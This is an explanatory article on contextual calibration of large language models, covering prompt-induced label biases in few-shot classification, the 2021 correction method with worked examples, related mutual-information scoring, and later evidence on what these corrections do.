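# Contextual calibration of large language models: prompt-induced label bias, the 2021 correction, and the dispute over what it removes

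## How a language model classifies text from a few examples

Contextual calibration is a correction for large language models that sort text into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Such a model is often biased towards one class whatever the review contains. The correction measures this bias by running the model on a dummy text such as "N/A", then divides it out. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed the method in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) for GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced the year before, and it raised accuracy on their tests by as much as 30 percentage points. Later researchers have found tasks on which it helps little or does harm, and there is disagreement about what it does even where it helps. It may remove the bias, replace it with a different one, or leave it unchanged and only move the point at which the model switches answers.

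### From the next token to a label

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Its vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given a text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into next-token probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability would go to "Paris" and a little to "a", "the" and thousands of other tokens.

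The model learns these probabilities in pre-training, which adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token as probable as possible across a huge body of text. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) call a model with only this training a base model. They describe it as continuing text, with any correct answer a by-product of plausible continuation. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to do what a user asks. For example, OpenAI used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

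A machine for continuing text becomes a classifier once somebody writes a text whose natural continuation is the name of a class. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, did this by putting worked examples of a task into the text and leaving the weights alone. They called the examples demonstrations and typically used between 10 and 100, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once. A few-shot prompt holds a few demonstrations followed by the input that the model has to label; a zero-shot prompt holds none. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the idea with two short film reviews as demonstrations and a third as the input:

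```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The prompt ends where a sentiment word should come. The person who writes such a prompt chooses a format (here the words "Input:" and "Sentiment:" and the line breaks), a set of demonstrations, and their order. These choices have nothing to do with whether "Amazing." is praise, but they affect the model's accuracy. Using another pair of reviews as demonstrations and a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights, Zhao and colleagues measured 88.5% accuracy when the negative review came first and 51.3%, about the same as random guessing, when the positive one did.

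To read off an answer, one looks up the probabilities of the label names, the words that stand for the classes, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, write the rule down formally. With *x* for the input, *C* for the demonstrations and their format, and *L* for the set of label names:

predicted label = the *y* in *L* for which P(*y* | *x*, *C*) is largest

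Suppose that after the last "Sentiment:", the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.24 and "Negative" 0.06, with the remaining 0.70 spread over words like "Great" and "Good". Dividing the two labels' probabilities by their sum, 0.30, gives 0.80 and 0.20, which add up to one. This doesn't change which label has the higher probability, but it discards the information that most of the probability was on other words.

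The prompt writer also chooses the label names. For tasks with two classes, Brown and colleagues preferred meaningful names, such as "True" and "False", to 0 and 1, because the model can then draw on what it has learned about those words. The drawback is that its answers also reflect how the words were used in the training text, including how often they appeared.

### Log-odds and the decision threshold

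With two labels, a single number can carry the comparison. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

log-odds = ln( P(Positive) / P(Negative) )

In the invented example, 0.80 divided by 0.20 is 4, so the log-odds is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. If the probabilities were swapped, it would be −1.39. A log-odds of zero means the model is undecided. Guo and Yuan (2026) note in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* that the log-odds exactly equals the difference between the two labels' logits, because the softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, which cancels. For the same reason, rescaling the probabilities doesn't change the log-odds (before rescaling, 0.24 divided by 0.06 is also 4).

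The decision threshold is the probability at which the predicted label changes. By convention it is 50%, or a log-odds of zero, so the model gives the more probable label. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of "Positive" for 25 test reviews and found it high for many of the negative ones too, so the 50% threshold produced many false positives. With a threshold of 0.68, the same model and prompt would have classified 94% of the validation set correctly. A probability of 0.68 corresponds to a log-odds of ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75.

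In a made-up example, a model gives two favourable reviews probabilities of 0.90 and 0.75 for "Positive", and two unfavourable ones 0.62 and 0.55. At a threshold of 0.50, it labels all four "Positive" and gets two right. At 0.68, it gets all four right. The model ranks the favourable reviews above the unfavourable ones in both cases, so the errors at 0.50 come from the threshold.

The same four scores in log-odds are 2.20, 1.10, 0.49 and 0.20. Subtracting 0.75 from each gives 1.45, 0.35, −0.26 and −0.55, which a threshold of zero classifies correctly. Subtracting a constant from every score therefore produces the same labels as raising the threshold by that constant. Much of the argument over contextual calibration depends on this equivalence, because a correction that appears to remove a bias can also be explained as a better choice of threshold. However, finding the best threshold directly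 requires labelled examples, and people who use few-shot prompts usually have very few.

### Accuracy, per-class accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly. Per-class accuracy is the same share within one class: of the reviews that really are negative, how many did the model call negative? Statisticians call this recall. Its counterpart, precision, is the share of a model's "Negative" answers that were right. The F1 score of a class combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, and Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a form of it that is easy to compute by hand:

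F1 of a class = 2 × correct answers in the class / (times the model predicted the class + times the class occurs)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

An imaginary model that answers "Positive" every time, tested on 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, gets all the positive ones right and all the negative ones wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Its F1 is 2 × 100 / (200 + 100), or 0.67, for the positive class and zero for the negative class. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.33. The table compares this model with three other imaginary ones on the same 200 reviews.

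| Imaginary model | Positive reviews right (of 100) | Negative reviews right (of 100) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Positive" | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reads the reviews, leans to "Positive" | 98 | 60 | 79% | 0.78 |
| Reads the reviews, errs evenly | 79 | 79 | 79% | 0.79 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the top two rows, or between the bottom two. Macro-F1 distinguishes the constant answer from the coin flip, but the third row's lean toward one label barely changes it. Only the per-class figures show that lean clearly.

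The pattern in the top row occurs in real models. Guo and Yuan tested five models with eight to nine billion weights, including Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, on 200 inputs per condition. When the label names were "circle" and "square" and the prompt contained eight demonstrations, all five models answered "circle" almost every time. Their accuracy was at chance level, which a reader might have attributed to a hard task.

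On an unbalanced test set, accuracy can make such a model look better than it is. If 180 of the 200 reviews were positive, always answering "Positive" would score 90%. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (Vickers, Monti and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem, usually called the accuracy paradox. Macro-F1 can also mislead, because two formulas share the name. The less common one averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, and Opitz reports that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy, while Fei and colleagues used macro-F1, so a ten-point gain in one paper is not necessarily equivalent to a ten-point gain in the other.

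### What counts as label bias

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, define label bias as a tendency to give some answers a higher probability regardless of the input. Under this definition, the bias may come from the label names, the demonstrations, their order or the format, but not from the text the model is supposed to judge.

This sets it apart from ordinary error, such as taking a sarcastic "What a triumph" at face value, where the cause is in the review itself. In the table, the model that errs evenly makes 42 mistakes of this sort, 21 in each direction. The leaning model also makes 42, but 40 of them are negative reviews that it calls positive. Lopsided errors suggest a bias but don't prove it, since negative reviews might simply be harder to classify (critics are more often sarcastic when they dislike a film). Better evidence comes from keeping the test inputs fixed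 and changing something irrelevant. When Zhao and colleagues swapped two demonstrations, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 51.3% on the same test reviews, so the difficulty of the reviews can't explain the drop.

Label bias also differs from social bias, the unequal treatment of groups of people. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, cites face-recognition datasets skewed by race and gender, the standard example of social bias in data. Label bias can occur in tasks that don't involve people, as the "circle" and "square" example shows. The terms are easy to confuse because Reif and Schwartz borrow one of their measures from fairness research, though they use it to compare classes of text. A moderation model that favours "hate" for every post has a label bias, and if it favours that label more strongly for posts by one group of people, it also has a social bias.

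### Two meanings of "calibration"

The title *Calibrate Before Use* alludes to the instructions on a measuring instrument, and Zhao and colleagues compare their method to calibrating weighing scales and voltage meters. A kitchen scale that shows 40 grams when empty will also be 40 grams out when weighing flour, so it needs to be set to zero first. In the prompt with "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film", they replaced "Amazing." with "N/A", and GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, a log-odds of about 0.48. Because "N/A" expresses no sentiment, the log-odds should have been zero.

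Metrologists, who study measurement, would quibble with the name "contextual calibration", because the method is what the JCGM's international vocabulary of their field calls a zero adjustment. This means making an instrument read zero when there is nothing to measure, as one does with an empty kitchen scale. The vocabulary distinguishes any such adjustment from calibration, which has to come first and establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known standards. For a language model, the known standards would be labelled examples, and contextual calibration does without them. It relies on "N/A" being a truly empty input.

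In machine learning, "calibration" usually means statistical calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated in this sense, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, Wang explains, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Zhao and colleagues state in a footnote that statistical calibration is not their goal.

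A model can be well calibrated in one sense and poorly calibrated in the other. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.51 for every review in the balanced set. Its confidence is 51% and its accuracy is 50%, so its calibration error is only 0.01, but it never answers "Negative". A second model is 99% confident in every answer and correctly classifies about 80 of the 100 reviews in each class. It doesn't favor either label, but its calibration error is 0.19.

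Recent work supports this distinction. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for language models that diagnose faults in computer systems, tracks how often a model predicts the positive class and states that this rate does not measure probabilistic calibration. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests the distinction directly by multiplying each class's probability by a fixed random factor, which creates an artificial label bias. The expected calibration error hardly changed, at 0.012 against 0.010, although the distortion did affect a procedure for adapting the classifier to new class proportions.

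## The three biases reported in 2021 and how they have held up

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration because they had found few-shot prompting unstable. They drew ten random sets of four film reviews from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and gave each set to the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 as demonstrations in all 24 possible orders. The order could affect accuracy as much as the choice of reviews, or more. Reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely above guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best results of the time.

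Adding demonstrations, using a larger model or changing the prompt format did not reliably help. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 demonstrations and, in some tests, with larger versions of GPT-3. On DBPedia, where the model picks one of 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues also wrote 14 more formats for the sentiment prompt, including conversations and imitation web pages. Some gave higher average accuracy, but accuracy still depended heavily on the demonstrations in each one.

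Newer models are generally less sensitive to the order of demonstrations, but this varies by model and task. In *Order Matters* (2025), the standard deviation of scores was 0.020 when only the order changed and 0.023 when the demonstrations themselves changed. A standard deviation of 0.020, or two points, would typically mean a gap of seven or eight points between the best and worst of 24 orders, compared with 39 points in GPT-3's worst case. Larger models varied less, but GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, was among the most sensitive to order. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), reordering the demonstrations changed at most 0.5% of the results of Google's Gemini Pro and Flash models on school mathematics, but 32–54% on programming problems, where many different programs can be correct.

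Adding demonstrations still does not guarantee better answers. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compares prompts with 0, 4 and 12 demonstrations. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.351 to 0.356 to 0.406, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse with four demonstrations than with none, and Qwen3-8B did best with four.

### Does bias explain the instability?

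Zhao and colleagues attributed the instability to three biases towards answers that are frequent in the prompt, near its end, or common in the pre-training text. (Fei and colleagues later added domain-label bias, which comes from words typical of the task's texts.) If they were right, prompts that give poor accuracy should also make a model favour some answers over others.

Reif and Schwartz tested this on newer models with five different sets of eight demonstrations per task. For the base Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters, F1 averaged 0.565 with the best set for each task and 0.355 with the worst. They measured how unevenly the model performed across classes by dividing the standard deviation of the per-class accuracies by overall accuracy. This relative standard deviation was 0.384 for the best sets and 1.083 for the worst, and its correlation with performance was −0.74.

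Part of this apparently strong support comes from how the measure is calculated. It divides by accuracy, so it rises when accuracy falls, even if the gaps between the classes stay the same. The other measure, the bias score, doesn't divide by accuracy. It measures how far the model's average label probabilities are from an even split, and it hardly differed between the best sets (0.068) and the worst (0.071). Its correlation with performance was only −0.30. Bias probably accounts for some of the instability in Llama-2, but these figures don't show that it accounts for most of it.

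### Majority label bias

Majority label bias is a tendency to give the answer that occurs most often among the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of positive and negative reviews in prompts with four demonstrations and counted how often GPT-3 answered "Positive". When one class outnumbered the other in the prompt, the model heavily favoured it, although the test reviews were evenly split. With a single demonstration, the model often repeated that demonstration's class, and they use this to explain why accuracy dropped when they went from no demonstrations to one.

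They found something similar in fact retrieval, where the model completes sentences such as "Obama was born in". After four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from one of them, when only 24.7% should have. Strictly speaking, this is evidence of copying rather than a preference for the majority answer, since the four demonstrations may all have different answers.

Attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, offer a plausible mechanism for both. A model contains hundreds of them. Each head gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to one. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) studied these heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J, using the meaningless label names "foo" and "bar". Disabling just 12 heads, about 1% of the total, cut average accuracy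 from 87.6% to 24.4%. These heads pick up label information where "foo" and "bar" occur in the prompt, and give more weight to demonstrations that resemble the input.

Since the attention weights have a fixed total, adding a "bar" demonstration reduces the weight on "foo". When Yu and Ananiadou removed one of two "foo" demonstrations, the heads' attention to "foo" fell and their attention to "bar" rose, as expected. They then boosted the signal from the rarer label, which reduced the change in accuracy caused by unbalanced demonstrations by 29.1% in Llama-7B and 14.9% in GPT-J. Most of the effect remained, so either the correction was too crude or these heads are only part of the cause.

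The main evidence against majority label bias comes from Reif and Schwartz. They tested Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on 197 tasks with two labels. Each prompt contained eight demonstrations, split 4–4, 5–3, 6–2, 7–1 or 8–0 between the labels. Performance and both measures of bias changed little until the split reached 7–1. Instruction-tuned versions were less sensitive to the split than base models.

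However, the averages may hide a real effect. For each uneven split, Reif and Schwartz built one prompt in favour of each label and pooled the results, and their measures capture the size of a model's bias but not its direction. Suppose a model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.60 after balanced demonstrations, which is a bias score of 0.10. A 6–2 split in favour of "yes" might raise this probability to 0.65, and a 6–2 split in favour of "no" might lower it to 0.55. The bias scores are then 0.15 and 0.05, and their average is still 0.10. Equal and opposite shifts cancel out in this way until they exceed the model's original bias, after which the average starts to rise. One would therefore see a flat line followed by a jump at 7–1 if moderate imbalance had no effect, but also if it had a steady effect smaller than the model's other biases. In either case, moderate imbalance isn't the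 main reason these models are biased.

Studies that track the direction of the shift do find the effect. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, measures the association between the majority label in a prompt with four film reviews and the label the model predicts. The association was weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read both images and text, raising the share of positive diagnoses among a fixed number of medical images used as demonstrations. The share of positive predictions rose almost in a straight line for both malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, except at two points on the X-ray task where every demonstration was positive. Guo and Yuan report from earlier work that robustness to skewed demonstrations varies widely between models and tasks, which is consistent with these mixed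 results.

Majority label bias is therefore real, and the evidence for it extends well beyond GPT-3. But balancing the demonstrations doesn't make a model unbiased. Guo and Yuan's prompts had equal numbers of each label whenever the number of demonstrations was even, and for many pairs of label names, their models still gave the same answer to nearly every input.

### Recency bias

Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, GPT-3 strongly favoured "Negative". After three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its predictions were "Negative", so the last review's position had more effect than the positive majority.

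The fact-retrieval task gave a weaker version of the same result. Zhao and colleagues compared how often the model repeated each demonstration's answer with how often that answer was correct. The excess was 8.5 percentage points for the first demonstration, 8.3 for the second, 14.3 for the third and 16.1 for the fourth. It was therefore larger in the second half of the prompt than in the first, but it did not rise steadily.

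Yu and Ananiadou traced recency bias to the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, which gives later labels more weight whatever they are. Removing that part from the 12 attention heads they studied reduced the spread in accuracy across demonstration orders by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. They suspect that much of the remaining spread arises in earlier layers, where position also affects how the model combines the input with nearby demonstrations.

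Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a similar bias toward recent labels in three newer base models with three to four billion weights, and a mechanism that opposes it. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels of demonstrations that match the input. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first demonstration to the last, so the last gets roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the attention of an equally relevant first one. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call "brakes", lower the score of the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled the brakes, the model preferred the last label in the prompt.

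With the brakes working, reordering twelve demonstrations did not change the average log-odds of the correct label, but it moved the log-odds by more than one on half of the individual prompts. A shift of one is enough to lower a probability from 0.60 to 0.36. A model can therefore have no recency bias on average and still be sensitive to order on a given prompt. Gao and Gao found a comparable set of brakes in Llama-3.2-3B, and in SmolLM3-3B three heads account for most of the order effect. The origin of the brakes is unclear. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on longer prompts, where recency bias reduces accuracy, did not strengthen them.

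If one tendency pushes a model toward a label and another holds it back, the net effect could be in either direction, and Guo and Yuan's experiments show both. Three of their five models are diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In one arrangement, the labels alternated, starting with a positive one ("positive" means the first word of a pair such as "true" and "false"). An odd number of demonstrations then ends on a positive label and contains one more positive than negative, so recency bias and majority label bias both predict more positive answers than after an even number.

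Several combinations of model and label names did the opposite. With the labels "true" and "false", one more "true" demonstration at the end of the prompt made Llama-3 less likely to answer "true". Its average log-odds in favour of "true" were between 3 and 4 after an even number of demonstrations and near zero after an odd number. With ten or more demonstrations, it answered "true" to 79–91% of inputs when the number was even, but to only 28–44% when it was odd. A mechanism that overcorrects for recent labels would produce this pattern, but Guo and Yuan analyse only the model's output layer and don't explain it.

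Some results in the same study fit recency bias. When Guo and Yuan put all the positive demonstrations first and all the negative ones last, the oscillation disappeared and several preferences shifted towards the final label. With eight demonstrations labelled "ancient" or "modern", three of the five models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time when the labels alternated. When the labels were grouped, with "modern" last, all five models answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. The instruction-tuned diffusion model switched from "cat" to "dog" in the same way. A run of identical labels at the end seems to have a different effect from a single final label. That would also explain why GPT-3's answers were so lopsided for prompts ending in two negative reviews, though not for the prompt ending in only one.

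There is good evidence for a pull towards recent labels inside GPT-J and several Llama and Qwen models. Even so, one can't always predict the answer from the last label in the prompt. This worked for GPT-3 in 2021 but failed for some label names in the 2026 experiments.

### Common token bias

Common token bias is a model's tendency to produce words that are common in its pre-training text. In fact retrieval, GPT-3 often answered with a well-known entity such as "America" when the correct answer was a rare one. In classification, a frequent label name may give its class an advantage. Zhao and colleagues tested this on DBPedia without demonstrations. The dataset's 14 classes have equal numbers of texts, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the classes, the frequency of a label name correlated at 0.67 with how often the model predicted it.

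The evidence for common token bias is thinner than for the other two biases. With only 14 label names, a correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.9. The word frequencies came from Google Ngrams, which counts words in scanned books and only approximates GPT-3's training text. Some of the gap between how often GPT-3 predicted "book" and "artist" may also be ordinary classification error, since an article about a novelist is likely to mention books.

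Guo and Yuan tested the idea more directly. They kept the demonstrations fixed and exchanged only the label names, so any change in the model's preference had to come from the words. They then looked at cases where a model gave nearly all its answers to one label and one label name was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other. The model favoured the more frequent word in 7 of these 14 cases, as expected by chance. They later added three pairs of label names with equal length in tokens. In seven of the nine lopsided cases there, the model favoured the less frequent word when its preference was measured without any context.

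These samples are also small, and they come from different models and a different kind of prompt, so they don't refute the correlation in GPT-3. They do show that word frequency poorly predicts which label a current model with eight or nine billion parameters will favour.

Word frequencies in the training text have some influence on a model's answers. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on four bodies of text and tested them on ten benchmarks without demonstrations. On every benchmark, accuracy was higher when the word frequencies of the training text more closely matched those of the benchmark. But the researchers did not measure label preferences, and a model can be more accurate on familiar vocabulary without preferring the more common of two label names.

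Another possible way to avoid the problem is to use interchangeable label names with no particular meaning, such as A, B, C and D. Reif and Schwartz compared 18 tasks that had such labels with their full collection. Models were usually less biased on these tasks, especially with few or no demonstrations, but were still far from unbiased. Instruction-tuned models given eight or more demonstrations were often more biased on them. Because the tasks differed as well as the labels, the comparison only suggests that label names are one source of bias among several.

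### A preference that exists before the demonstrations

Common token bias seems to depend on the probability the model assigns to each label name at the point where the answer belongs, which can differ greatly from the word's overall frequency. For example, a word may be common in books but rarely follow "Answer:". *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) derives a theoretical link, for prompts without demonstrations, between a classifier's preference for a class and the language model's prior probability for the label word.

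Guo and Yuan measured such priors with two tests, neither of which included demonstrations. In the first they gave the model an input followed by "Answer:", and in the second they gave it only "Answer:". The label with the higher probability matched the one that the model came to favour with at least four demonstrations in 33 of 45 lopsided cases (73%) on the first test and 28 of 37 (76%) on the second. Chance would give about half on either test. When the prior was strong, with a log-odds of more than 1 in either direction, the labels matched in 24 of 29 cases on the first test and 18 of 21 on the second.

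The prior predicts the direction of a bias better than it predicts whether there will be one. Without demonstrations, two of the diffusion models favoured "positive" over "negative" to a similar degree, with average probabilities of 0.77 for LLaDA and 0.70 for iLLaDA. With demonstrations, LLaDA favoured "positive" so heavily that its accuracy was about 50%, while iLLaDA's predictions were balanced and 87–96% correct. The two models had different training data, and something in iLLaDA's training allowed the demonstrations to override the prior.

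Demonstrations can also reverse a model's prior preference between labels. Without them, LLaDA preferred "moral" to "immoral" by a log-odds of 2.05, but after 30 demonstrations it preferred "immoral" by 8.62. The prior is also much less predictive when there are more than two labels. In a follow-up with four classes of news article, the label that the model favoured matched its prior in 144 of 435 lopsided cases, or 33%, against 25% by chance. Guo and Yuan call this evidence observational because they compared priors with outcomes but did not alter the priors.

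In two-label tasks with models of eight or nine billion parameters, the best-supported explanation for which label a model favours is a prior preference for that label's name. Majority label bias has the broadest support, from GPT-3 and GPT-J to recent models that read images, but it tends to be weaker in larger and instruction-tuned language models. There is good evidence that recency bias operates inside models of up to about seven billion parameters, but poor evidence that it can be used to predict their answers. The evidence for common token bias as originally described, an effect of word frequency, is mainly one correlation in GPT-3. How these biases affect the largest current models is mostly an open question, because the tests on Gemini measure how many results change when the demonstrations move, not which label the model favours.

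## Contextual calibration and the argument for it

Majority label bias, recency bias and common token bias have different sources, but Zhao and colleagues found that together they usually shifted GPT-3's label probabilities towards some answers. Anyone who can measure such a shift can undo it without knowing which bias caused it. Contextual calibration measures the shift separately for each prompt, and needs no labelled examples beyond the demonstrations and no access to the model's weights.

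### The procedure

For a classification task, the method has five steps.

1. Keep the few-shot prompt exactly as it is, with the same format and the same demonstrations in the same order.
2. In place of the input, put a content-free input, a dummy text meant to carry no evidence for any label. Zhao and colleagues used three of these: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string.
3. Run the model on each dummy, read off the probabilities of the label names and rescale them to add up to one. Then average the three results label by label. The average is the reference distribution, the method's estimate of the bias.
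4. Run the model on a real input, rescale its label probabilities in the same way, and divide each one by that label's probability in the reference distribution.
5. Answer with the label that has the largest result.

The method requires three extra runs per prompt, however many inputs follow. It is called "contextual" because the reference distribution is only valid for the prompt that produced it. Another order of the same demonstrations may give "N/A" quite different probabilities.

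In matrix form, *p* is the list of label probabilities for a real input and *p*_cf the reference distribution ("cf" for content-free):

q = softmax(W p + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here diag(*p*_cf) is a diagonal matrix of the reference probabilities. Multiplying by its inverse, W, divides each label's probability by that label's reference probability. The softmax doesn't change which entry is largest, so Zhao and colleagues leave it out when they make predictions.

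Zhao and colleagues took the formula from statistical calibration, where one normally fits W and *b* to labelled examples. Temperature scaling, the simplest such method in Wang's survey, divides all the logits by a single number chosen on a validation set. It makes a model more or less confident but never changes its answer, whereas contextual calibration is meant to change answers. Researchers usually apply such formulas to logits, but Zhao and colleagues applied theirs to probabilities because OpenAI's interface returned nothing else. This makes little difference to predictions. Dividing a probability by a constant subtracts a constant from its logarithm, so the method amounts to adding a fixed offset to each label's logit.

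For tasks in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing a label, *p* covers the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues correct only the first token of the answer, which in their experience nearly determined the rest. For these tasks, setting W to the identity matrix and *b* to −*p*_cf worked better, so the method subtracts the reference probabilities instead of dividing by them.

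They give no reason beyond the higher accuracy, but a plausible one is that division inflates the scores of rare tokens. Suppose a sensible answer rises from a probability of 0.1 on the dummy input to 0.5 on the real input, while an irrelevant token rises from 0.000001 to 0.00002. Division ranks the irrelevant token higher, with a score of 20 against 5, while subtraction ranks the sensible answer higher, with 0.4 against 0.000019.

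### A worked example with two labels

In the prompt with "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film", GPT-3 gave "N/A" a probability of 61.8% for "Positive", which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". (For simplicity, this example uses "N/A" as the only dummy.) Suppose the model now gives a real review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Without calibration, the answer is "Positive". With it, the scores are:

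Positive: 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.971

Negative: 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.047

The answer changes to "Negative". The model found the review slightly less positive than "N/A", and the method treats "N/A" as the zero point.

For two labels, one can work out in advance which answers will change. If *p* is the model's probability for "Positive", the calibrated answer is "Positive" when

p / 0.618 > (1 − p) / 0.382

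Rearranging gives *p* / (1 − *p*) > 0.618 / 0.382, which holds exactly when *p* > 0.618. So the procedure moves the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.618. In log-odds, it subtracts ln(0.618 / 0.382), or 0.48, from every input's score and leaves the threshold at zero. Guo and Yuan write the method as the original log-odds minus the log-odds of the reference distribution.

With two labels, subtracting the reference probabilities gives the same answers as dividing by them, because *p* − 0.618 exceeds (1 − *p*) − 0.382 exactly when *p* exceeds 0.618, which is also the threshold for division. The two methods can disagree when there are three or more labels. For example, if the reference probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and the test probabilities are 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15, division gives the third label and subtraction gives the first. Division still shifts the log-odds between any two labels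 by a fixed amount, so a task with four labels has three independent shifts.

The threshold of 0.618 need not be the best one. For the sentiment prompt that Zhao and colleagues plotted, the best threshold was 0.68, though they don't say whether this was also the prompt that gave "N/A" 61.8%. If it was, calibration would have subtracted 0.48 from the log-odds, about two thirds of the best correction, 0.75. In the made-up example of four reviews, a threshold of 0.68 classifies all four correctly, but 0.618 classifies only three correctly because the unfavourable review at 0.62 is still labelled positive.

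The formula's outputs are not confidences. When the model gives a review a 99% probability of "Positive", the formula produces scores of 1.602 and 0.026. Softmax converts these to 83% and 17%, while dividing each score by their sum gives 98% and 2%. Both versions choose "Positive", but nothing in the method justifies either percentage.

### Mutual-information scoring

Brown and colleagues had already divided each answer's probability by its probability without the input when they tested GPT-3 on three multiple-choice datasets, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE. They measured the probability without the input after a bare "Answer:" or "A:", and used this method because it raised accuracy on development data. On most of their other tasks, they corrected only for the length of the answer.

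Two months after *Calibrate Before Use*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, developed the idea into a general method for prompts without demonstrations. Its score for an answer *y* is

P(y | question) / P(y | domain premise)

The domain premise is a short text that shows what sort of answer should follow, usually the end of the question. In "The bar closed because", it is "because". The ratio of an answer's probability after the full question to its probability after the domain premise alone measures how much more probable the answer becomes once the model has seen the question. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information.

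When there are no demonstrations and the labels are single words, mutual-information scoring is nearly the same calculation as contextual calibration. Zhao and colleagues replace the input with "N/A" and keep the rest of the prompt, while Holtzman and colleagues keep only the end of the prompt. Mutual-information scoring also works when each question has its own set of answers, as in most multiple-choice tests.

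Holtzman and colleagues also had a different reason for dividing. They argued that phrases with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability, and they wanted to correct for that rather than for a preference caused by the prompt. In their example, a question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "puddle", which is wrong. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle". Dividing by each phrase's probability after the domain premise compensates for the rarity of "whirlpool bath".

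Holtzman and colleagues tested this explanation by reversing the questions in COPA, a dataset of causes and effects. They asked which of two beginnings made one ending more probable, rather than which of two endings was more probable after one beginning. With a single ending to score, phrases can't compete, and all the scoring methods give identical answers. They concluded that competition was the main reason plain probabilities had done worse. Their figures give this conclusion limited support. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probabilities in four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, left one unchanged and lowered it in three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%), so division may well help for other reasons.

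In tests without demonstrations on the five datasets that both papers used, mutual-information scoring beat contextual calibration on all five with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and on four with the 175-billion-parameter version. However, Holtzman and colleagues copied the calibration figures from Zhao and colleagues and ran their own method with their own prompts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the prompt wording. They also tested mutual-information scoring on the 15 sentiment formats from *Calibrate Before Use*. Average accuracy rose for all eight models, but the standard deviation across formats also rose for seven of them. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the average rose from 56.1% to 66.2% and the standard deviation from 9.0 to 15.7 points.

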